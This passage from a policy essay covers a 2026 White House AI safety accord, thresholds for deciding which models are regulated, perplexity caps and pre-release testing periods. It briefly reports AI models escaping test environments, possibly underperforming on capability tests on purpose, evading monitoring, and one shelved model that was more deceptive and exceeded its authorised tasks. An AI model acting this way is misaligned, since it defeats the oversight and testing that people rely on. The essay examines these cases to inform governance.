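The accord contained no deadlines, so a company that had done nothing could always say it was about to start. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the six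 companies and agreed on dates.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. The first two columns below show what each company agreed to do, and the other two show the results of the same test as before.

| Due | Commitment | What would clearly break it | What remains open |
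|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Having no team | Its size, powers and access to models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Having hired nobody | What the auditor examines, when the work ends and who sees the result |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Announcing nothing | When the controls must be working |
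| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Having no standards | How strict they must be and who may read them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Making no attempt to hold the meeting | What happens if the committee finds a breach |

The dates are an improvement. From 1 January 2027, a company that has not hired an auditor has broken its commitment, however anyone interprets "robust". The dates also came only nine weeks after the signing, which is quick compared with legislation.

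Outsiders may still struggle to find out which companies have met the deadlines, because only the roadmap has to be announced. A company could hire an auditor without naming the firm, form a team without describing it and adopt standards without publishing them. Journalists can ask all six companies to name their auditors on New Year's Day, and a refusal would be informative, but it would not break the commitment. The first two deadlines may also change nothing at some companies, which could meet them with arrangements they already had.

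The order of the deadlines creates another difficulty. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The auditor could help write the standards in January, but it would then be checking its own work. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, but no audit has to be complete by then, so the committee's first review may rest on what the company's own staff tell it.

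There is still no deadline for finishing an audit, as Stan pointed out on 6 December. An auditor hired on 31 December could begin in the spring and report in the autumn, after the company had released several new models. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there is no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards.

The December statement also differs from the accord in ways that could matter in a dispute. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples, whereas the statement refers to "critical areas". The statement says models must not access systems in "unexpected" ways, rather than "unintended" ones as in the accord. A company that had seen a model break out of several tests could hardly call the next escape unexpected, though it would still be unintended. The statement also describes the auditor as someone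 hired "to monitor model safety", which sounds broader than checking whether controls operate as intended. This wording may be meant to extend the auditor's job, or it may just be loose drafting. Neither document says which of the two prevails if they conflict.

The White House could close most of these gaps without a new law. It could ask each company to name its auditor, have the first audit finished by 30 June 2027, send the full report to the task force and publish a summary a month later. Each step would be easy to check, and a company that objected would have to explain which part it could not do. A penalty for missing the date would be harder to add, because the task force would need legal power to impose one.

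### Defence and criticism

Trump's case for the accord is that the companies understand their models and the government does not. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, and he praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang denied that safety conflicts with innovation, arguing that "safety is how trust is earned", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

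Zuckerberg and Amodei, who also signed, made the more modest claim that the accord was a start, which is easier to defend. Congress was deadlocked, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had already made the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete. Like the 2023 commitments, the accord could be in place while legislators were still arguing, and officials were adding dates to it within ten weeks.

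Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but warned that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Trump's argument supports relying on expert auditors more than on the companies' word. If models are too complex for officials to inspect, the government has more reason to want a specialist's report. The accord already has the companies hiring specialists, but it doesn't require them to share the findings with the government.

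The *Dumfries House Principles* of December 2026 are much vaguer than the accord. King Charles invited AI companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and two months of negotiation followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the signatories, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The ten principles include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", keeping humans in control and respecting human dignity. Outsiders can't check whether a model respects dignity enough in the way they can check whether a company has a board committee. It was also unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are barely a national commitment, since a charity wrote them at a king's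 invitation.

Critics of the accord focus on enforcement. Duball noted that nobody had announced a mechanism for upholding it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The December deadlines did not address his objection. A news report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) says the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" but still calls the accord nonbinding. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that it is unknown what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing them.

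The president, who signed the accord himself, can still enforce it informally by publicly embarrassing a company. Companies that want government contracts or help with data centres have reason to avoid that. But this pressure depends on whom the president wants to embarrass. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, while Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" for the president's movement. The accord does not require the White House to treat their companies alike if both miss the same deadline.

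The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, may offer a more formal route. Trump did not mention it when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but five days later he made its chairman one of the task force's leaders. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, the commission might treat that as deception. It would have a much weaker case against a company that openly admitted missing the date.

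## Choosing which models are covered and what is measured

The White House accord lets each signatory decide which of its models need controls. Legislators who want to put duties on only some developers need a *trigger*, a measurable condition that brings a model or company under an obligation. They have mainly used the amount of computation used in training, the developer's revenue and the model's abilities in tests. Nobody can measure danger directly before harm occurs, so a trigger relies on a *proxy*, a quantity that officials can measure and expect to rise with the danger.

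### Training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold ten times higher, requiring companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and California and New York later wrote the same figure into their frontier AI laws.

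Compute appeals to legislators because developers know early how much they will use. A company has to book chips and electricity before it starts a large training run, so a legal duty can begin before the model exists, which is earlier than any test of the model's abilities could trigger one. European rules give a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it reaches the compute threshold or learns that it will.

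For the usual kind of language model, a short formula approximates the compute in the main training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. To predict each token, the computer uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each of them, which makes six. Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

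C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost ten times the European threshold but 4% below the American one. The main run, called pretraining, is only the first stage. In post-training, developers turn the raw model into a useful product, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The company may also have used an older model to generate some of the training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an older model of the same size would need about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to generate six trillion tokens.

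| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pretraining, plus post-training that adds 10% | 1.056 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Pretraining, plus writing six trillion tokens of training text | 1.008 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

If a law referred only to "training compute", the developer could choose the first row. California's statute closes part of this gap by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training text, which California's definition does not mention.

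Post-training can add far more than 10%. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever-larger pretraining runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. A rule that ignored post-training would have missed much of what made those models better.

Even a clear definition can be hard to check near the threshold. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so using the full number in the formula overestimates the compute several times over. Outsiders who don't know N or D can estimate compute from the hardware instead. With 30,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed, the example run would take about 93 days. But an inspector who knew the number of chips and days, and knew only that the chips ran at between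 35% and 45% of full speed, would estimate between 8.4 × 10²⁵ and 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, and would need the company's own records to tell which side of the threshold the model was on.

A more serious problem is that developers keep learning to do more with less compute. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including post-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the statement covered only most of the models, so the largest, such as Mythos, may have used more.

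If Anthropic's figures are right, some of the best models of 2026 were not "frontier models" under California law. The company would still be a frontier developer if one of its models exceeded the law's threshold, but the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to its models below that threshold.

### Revenue

The laws in California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators use this threshold to spare university groups and small companies paperwork they cannot afford, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

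Revenue is the easiest of the three to verify, because accountants already calculate it and tax authorities already check it. California also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot avoid the heaviest duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary. But California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that began selling in January 2027 and earned $600 million by December would not face those duties until 2028.

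A trigger based on sales misses developers that have plenty of money but sell little. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train a model with five times the threshold compute and sell nothing. In California it would have to publish a report on the model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered such a developer if the training compute had cost more than $100 million. Spending is a better guide than sales to whether a developer can afford to test its model.

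### Tested capability

Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring what governments care about. One example is the classified cyber test under Executive Order 14409. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a comparable test for biological weapons. Testers ask novices to simulate a core sequence of steps in an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much access raises their success rate. A rule could cover any model that raises the success rate by more than a set amount.

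Only someone with access to the model and the right expertise can run a capability test. The result comes after the company has paid for the training, when it has a strong reason to release the model. A capability trigger also cannot impose duties during training, when several of the 2026 incidents happened.

A pass is also hard to interpret. If novices who use the model do no better than those who don't, the model may be harmless, or the testers may have prompted it badly. The model might also have performed worse on purpose. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded work on such tests, pointed out that commitments conditional on a model's capabilities depend on accurate evaluations, and judged that evaluations were not on track to support such commitments.

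Tests also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, was a standard measure of language models for years. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By 2025 GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2%, and companies stopped reporting the scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. A law with a threshold of 85% would have singled out the most capable model of early 2023, but two years later regulators could have learned almost nothing from that threshold about which models were ahead.

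Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids some of this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It can add harder tests as old ones become too easy, while keeping models from different years comparable. A single scale is less useful for a rule about one danger, because a model could have a modest overall score and still be very good at finding software flaws.

Officials also have to decide whether to publish the test. Developers can train their models to do well or badly on a public test. But if the test is secret, as under the American order, a developer cannot know in advance whether the rule will cover its model.

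### Activity, capability, safeguards and harm

A trigger determines who has duties under a commitment. The commitment also needs a measure of whether they have fulfilled those duties. The available measures differ in how directly they measure safety and how easily an outsider can check them.

| What is measured | Example of a commitment | Can outsiders check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity:** what the company does | Run a listed set of tests before release | Yes, if they can see the records |
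| **Capability:** what the model can do | Withhold any model that helps novices with a listed weapons task | Partly, with access to the model and good tests |
| **Safeguard performance:** how often protections hold | Block 99% of a set of dangerous requests | Partly, for the attacks in the set |
| **Outcome:** harm that occurs | Cause no unauthorised entry into other organisations' systems | For visible and frequent harms; hardly at all for rare catastrophes |

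Activity is the easiest to check because it leaves records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing by type of work and publish the totals. In their example, research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute in normal times and 20% when it has agreed to slow down. They concede that the basic version could not verify a slowdown, because companies would have reason to mislabel their work, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Auditors could use such a log to check that a company had moved chips from research to serving customers, but not to judge whether the remaining research was safe. A count of the tests a company ran has the same limit, because it does not measure how good the tests were.

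Safeguard performance is a more direct measure, but small samples can mislead. If testers send a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% (with no failures in n independent trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n). At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 such requests a year would answer 1,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the tested ones, but attackers keep looking for wording that nobody tested. A commitment to a refusal rate should therefore specify who chooses the attacks and how often they change.

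All the other measures are meant to predict harm. Regulators could count harms such as AI-assisted fraud or intrusions directly, much as they count factories' toxic emissions, though they would often struggle to show which model was involved. For catastrophes, the absence of past cases is very weak evidence of safety. Ten years would pass without a disaster about 90% of the time if the annual chance were 1%, and 99% of the time if it were 0.1%. Ten years without one would therefore barely help anyone decide which figure was right, and a government that waited for better evidence would not get it until a disaster happened.

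For now, then, a commitment has to rest mainly on activity, with capability and safeguard tests added where an outsider can repeat them.

### When a measure drifts from its purpose

Regulators and courts apply a rule as it is worded, so a rule worded in terms of a proxy can fail to serve the purpose legislators had in mind. Writers on AI law call this the *governance misspecification problem*. The proxy may have been a poor choice from the start, or later technology may have made a good proxy obsolete.

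Compute thresholds can become outdated even if every company behaves honestly. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, below even the European threshold. A legislator who wanted to cover every model with that ability would have to keep lowering the threshold, while one who wanted to cover only the leading models might have to raise it, because the largest training runs keep growing and ordinary models eventually pass the old threshold. Whether 10²⁶ has become too high or too low therefore depends on what the threshold is for.

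Companies can also cause the drift. In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. *Goodhart's law* is now the more general principle that a measure tends to become less reliable when people have a reason to influence it. If duties begin at 10²⁶ operations, the developer in the example has a reason to stop training at 9.6 × 10²⁵. It could then improve the model in ways the rule does not count, such as by running it for longer on each question after release. It could also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which transfers some of the ability with a fraction of the compute.

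Outsiders can't always tell whether a developer is deliberately avoiding a compute threshold. Nothing in Anthropic's disclosure suggests that it kept its models below 10²⁶ operations to avoid regulation, and saving money is reason enough to train efficiently. California's rule would miss those models whatever the company's motive.

### The proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed perplexity as a measure that would capture some of the efficiency gains that compute does not capture. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He published the company's own figures, although they would show competitors where it stood.

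Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower value means better predictions. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

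OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99 and reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

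Under the proposal, companies would agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. They would then move to the next limit. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued more broadly for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. They thought shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind. In September, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment, and they wrote that the pause had come at "a real competitive cost".

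Perplexity is useful because developers can measure it before post-training begins and because it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as exam scores do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Perplexity also falls when a developer finds a way to train a better raw model with the same compute. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right one.

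Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) called loss an excellent research tool but identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The table gives some of his figures for OpenAI's models, as listed by the Japanese news site in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability scores come from an internal Anthropic index.

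| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. For example, a company could stay above a limit measured on code by leaving most code out of pretraining and teaching it later. The third, an example of Goodhart's law, is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be a more dangerous path.

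Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival and supplied the capability index himself, so independent evidence is useful. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used Epoch AI's index to study reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the most capable of these models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a year's progress would take nearly two years under a cap. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly, and treats a halving of the pace as the most a cap would slow progress. Companies under a cap would put more money and staff into post-training. But even a much smaller slowdown could give safety researchers useful time.

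OpenAI's record also shows how much progress a cap could miss. Mowshowitz points out that the company's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, so most of its progress did not come from lowering that loss. A cap at GPT-4's level would hardly have restrained it. But the loss began to fall steeply again from GPT-5.3 onwards, and a cap set in late 2025 would have had a large effect.

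Part of the flat stretch may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. For example, suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 250. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses are 1.0 and 1.25, so the second looks much worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. However, OpenAI and Anthropic would still each be testing on their own private code, and Kaplan warns that only the trends are comparable. An outside body could run every company's raw models on a secret set of fresh text, but the companies would have to give it access to models they normally keep private.

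Choosing where to set the limit would be even harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. Developers did not know that models with a loss of 0.76 could solve open mathematical problems until their own models reached that loss. A limit of 0.70 would therefore have to be set without knowing what a model at 0.70 can do. It could still work as a checkpoint where companies stop and show that they can monitor the model they have.

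The proposal is unfinished as a commitment. Constantin (2026) found in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman's essay did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also raised the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies. His combination is harder to game, but the last two measures have no settled unit, whereas companies already calculate their models' loss. The two proposals are compatible, since companies could start reporting loss on a common test now and add the other measures as researchers agree on how to take them. Altman has suggested that the accord's signatories discuss perplexity at the standards meetings they promised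 to hold.

### Keeping the numbers current

Opponents of fixed thresholds can argue that a flexible duty to take reasonable care would not go out of date the way thresholds do. Within three years the compute threshold failed to cover some leading models, and within about five MMLU scores no longer distinguished between them. Pretraining loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025. Legislators may need years to amend a statute, and in the meantime companies have to spend time on tests that no longer matter while a more dangerous model falls outside the rule.

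But unless a court or regulator says what such a duty requires, the company decides. A numerical threshold lets outsiders identify a breach even if the number is somewhat wrong. The size of the error also depends on how often officials revise the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a threshold updated annually will be off by at most a factor of three, and one updated every three years by at most a factor of 27.

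The legislature can therefore put the purpose in the statute and let a body that can act faster set the threshold. The EU did this by giving the Commission power to amend the 10²⁵ threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. However, companies cannot plan around a threshold that keeps changing, and they will lobby over each revision.

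A relative threshold, such as the five most capable models in the world, would update automatically as new models arrive. The UK's 2023 definition of a frontier model works roughly like this. But under a purely relative rule, a model that could help someone build a weapon would no longer be covered once five others had overtaken it, even though it would still be dangerous.

Using several triggers can help, depending on how legislators combine them. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute line and the revenue line, so a developer below either line avoids them. The EU's triggers work as alternatives. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, so a company that trains below the line to avoid the rule could still be covered. Regulators can then use compute for its best purpose,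 identifying early which models to examine, and use tests to decide which of those models need the strictest controls.

Legislators can also regulate how a company makes decisions. They might require it to look for new dangers before each release, explain in writing why its tests are adequate and replace a test once most models pass it. These duties do not depend on a particular number, so they go out of date more slowly. They are also easier to satisfy on paper, as is the accord's promise to check that controls are "operating as intended". A company can write a long and careful explanation justifying an inadequate test, so someone outside the company has to be able to reject that explanation.

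## Time before release and government review

To reject a company's safety case before release, an outsider needs enough time to test the model. People who complain that companies deploy frontier models too rapidly are objecting partly to how little time testers get and partly to how fast the whole field moves. A rule can give testers another month with a model without slowing the development of the next one.

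### Measures of pace

Suppose a company's staff start using a new model on 1 February. The company finalizes the release version on 1 March, gives it to outside testers on 10 March, and releases it on 31 March. Staff then had 58 days to use the model before release, the company held the final version for 30 days, and outsiders had 21 days to test it. A commitment could set a minimum or maximum for any of these periods. It could also require a company to have outsiders test a given share of its models before release.

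Companies do not routinely publish the dates needed to calculate these figures. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release in March 2023. Later figures are much shorter, but they measure testing time rather than the whole period between training and release. OpenAI reportedly compressed its own testing of GPT-4o into a week, and METR had access to early versions of OpenAI's o3 for about three weeks before its release in April 2025.

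| Measure | Figures for named models | How a company could meet a target without improving safety |
|---|---|---|
| Days from finished model to release | GPT-4: about 200 | Declare the model finished early and keep changing it |
| Days outside testers have with it | o3: about 21, with early versions | Give testers a weaker or unfinished version |
| Share of releases that outsiders test first | No routine company figures | Release big changes as "updates" to a tested model |
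| Days of internal use before release | No routine company figures | Describe everyday use by staff as testing |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of test results, offers some indirect evidence about whether outside testers get models before release. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025, the day OpenAI released it, so its testers must have had the model earlier. It added Claude Opus 4.5 25 days after release and Gemini 3 Pro 77 days after. A late entry doesn't prove that outsiders lacked early access, because METR has limited staff and sometimes publishes long after it starts testing.

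According to METR's description of its work, one kind of test usually takes at least one to two weeks. Testers first set up access to the model and adjust the software that lets the model use tools. Then they run about 1,000 attempts, six for each task. In theory the attempts take a day, but equipment fails, and people have to check whether the model cheated. A promise to give testers three days would be specific and easy to verify, but of little use for work like this.

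It is unclear whether a commitment should lengthen or shorten the period when a model is used only inside the company. A longer period may let staff discover problems before the public encounters them. But the company can also use the unreleased model to speed up its research, and the model can escape or cause damage while only insiders know what it can do. This period is also the hardest for outsiders to study. Anthropic let METR examine how far AI was accelerating its research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

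A useful commitment would define when the review period starts and ends. A company could promise that, at least 30 days before releasing a model, it will give the national testing institute the version it intends to release. It could also promise to restart the count after any material change and to publish the handover and release dates on release day. The institute could check the handover date against its own records.

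### Time horizons and what changes in a month

Whether 30 days is long depends partly on how quickly models improve. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and the horizon does not measure how long the model can work unattended.

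METR gives each model many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *a* and *b* are numbers estimated for the model, the probability of success is roughly:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

The probability is one half when a = b × log₂ t, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b). The model's chance of success still varies between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

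From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, or seven months, according to METR (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If that pace continues, growth over *d* days is:

growth = 2^(d/110) − 1

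because 3.6 months is about 110 days. For a 30-day review, this gives 21%.

| Waiting time | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 5% |
| 30 days | 21% | 11% |
| Six weeks | 30% | 16% |
| 90 days | 77% | 37% |

If the best model has a 27-hour horizon when its review begins, the trend implies that the longest horizon of any model will be about 33 hours after 30 days and about 35 hours after six weeks.

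The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% error would put growth in the horizons over 30 days between about 19% and 23%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

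Progress also comes in jumps. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to about 12, although the 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At that rate of release, a 30-day review would take up about 40% of the time before the next model. Whether the frontier moved during a given review would depend on which models developers released that month.

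A 21% longer horizon does not make a model 21% more capable or dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmark trends exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. In METR's own results, AI also does worse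 on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

These objections matter less for a review of cyber capabilities than for a forecast of AI doing all research. Breaking into a system is closer to the tasks METR measures, because a program can check whether it worked. For broader kinds of danger, the table probably overstates how much changes in a month, which makes a month-long review easier to defend.

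### Holding back a model and slowing the frontier

A 30-day review delays the release of a model but does not stop capabilities from growing in the meantime. While officials test one model, the company's researchers can train the next and its competitors can release theirs. If every model waits 30 days, the public always has the models that were finished a month ago. On METR's recent trend, the time horizons of those models would be about 17% shorter than those of the newest finished models. That percentage would stay constant, and the time horizons of public models would still double every 3.6 months.

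Anthropic's delay to its next model illustrates the difference. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

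Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated a much smaller effect on the world. Their median estimate, reported in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. They think their model slightly underestimates this effect.

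Both descriptions can be right. A six-week delay could make Anthropic fall behind its rivals, since they keep working, but it has much less effect on when someone builds a dangerous model. Anthropic continued its research, so by January its staff may have better methods than they would have used in November. In the meantime, it can use the chips intended for pretraining for other work, such as experiments and post-training existing models.

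The delay may still be worth having, because Anthropic could use the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, which would help even if the delay slowed no one. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay changed. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on post-training anyway. An auditor would need the original training schedule and a log of what the chips ran during the delay to answer that. Another reader thought an employee would expose a sham, which is possible but a poor substitute for the records.

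In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also argued for legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, which could slow the frontier more. The limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

| Measure | Modelled delay |
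|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff in AI progress | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

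The 14-day wait has a larger modelled effect than the six-week delay because it applies to each new model and interrupts the process by which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland stresses that the estimates are medians from wide distributions. The figures for the longer waiting period also assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. If AI helps researchers less than the forecasters think, making them wait two weeks to use it will slow progress less. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of the reasoning.

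Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, rather than just delaying its planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers never received the model that had failed its tests, as a release standard is meant to ensure, and they waited at most two months longer than planned for a new one. It is unclear from the reports whether OpenAI's staff kept using the shelved model, or how much of its training went into the successor.

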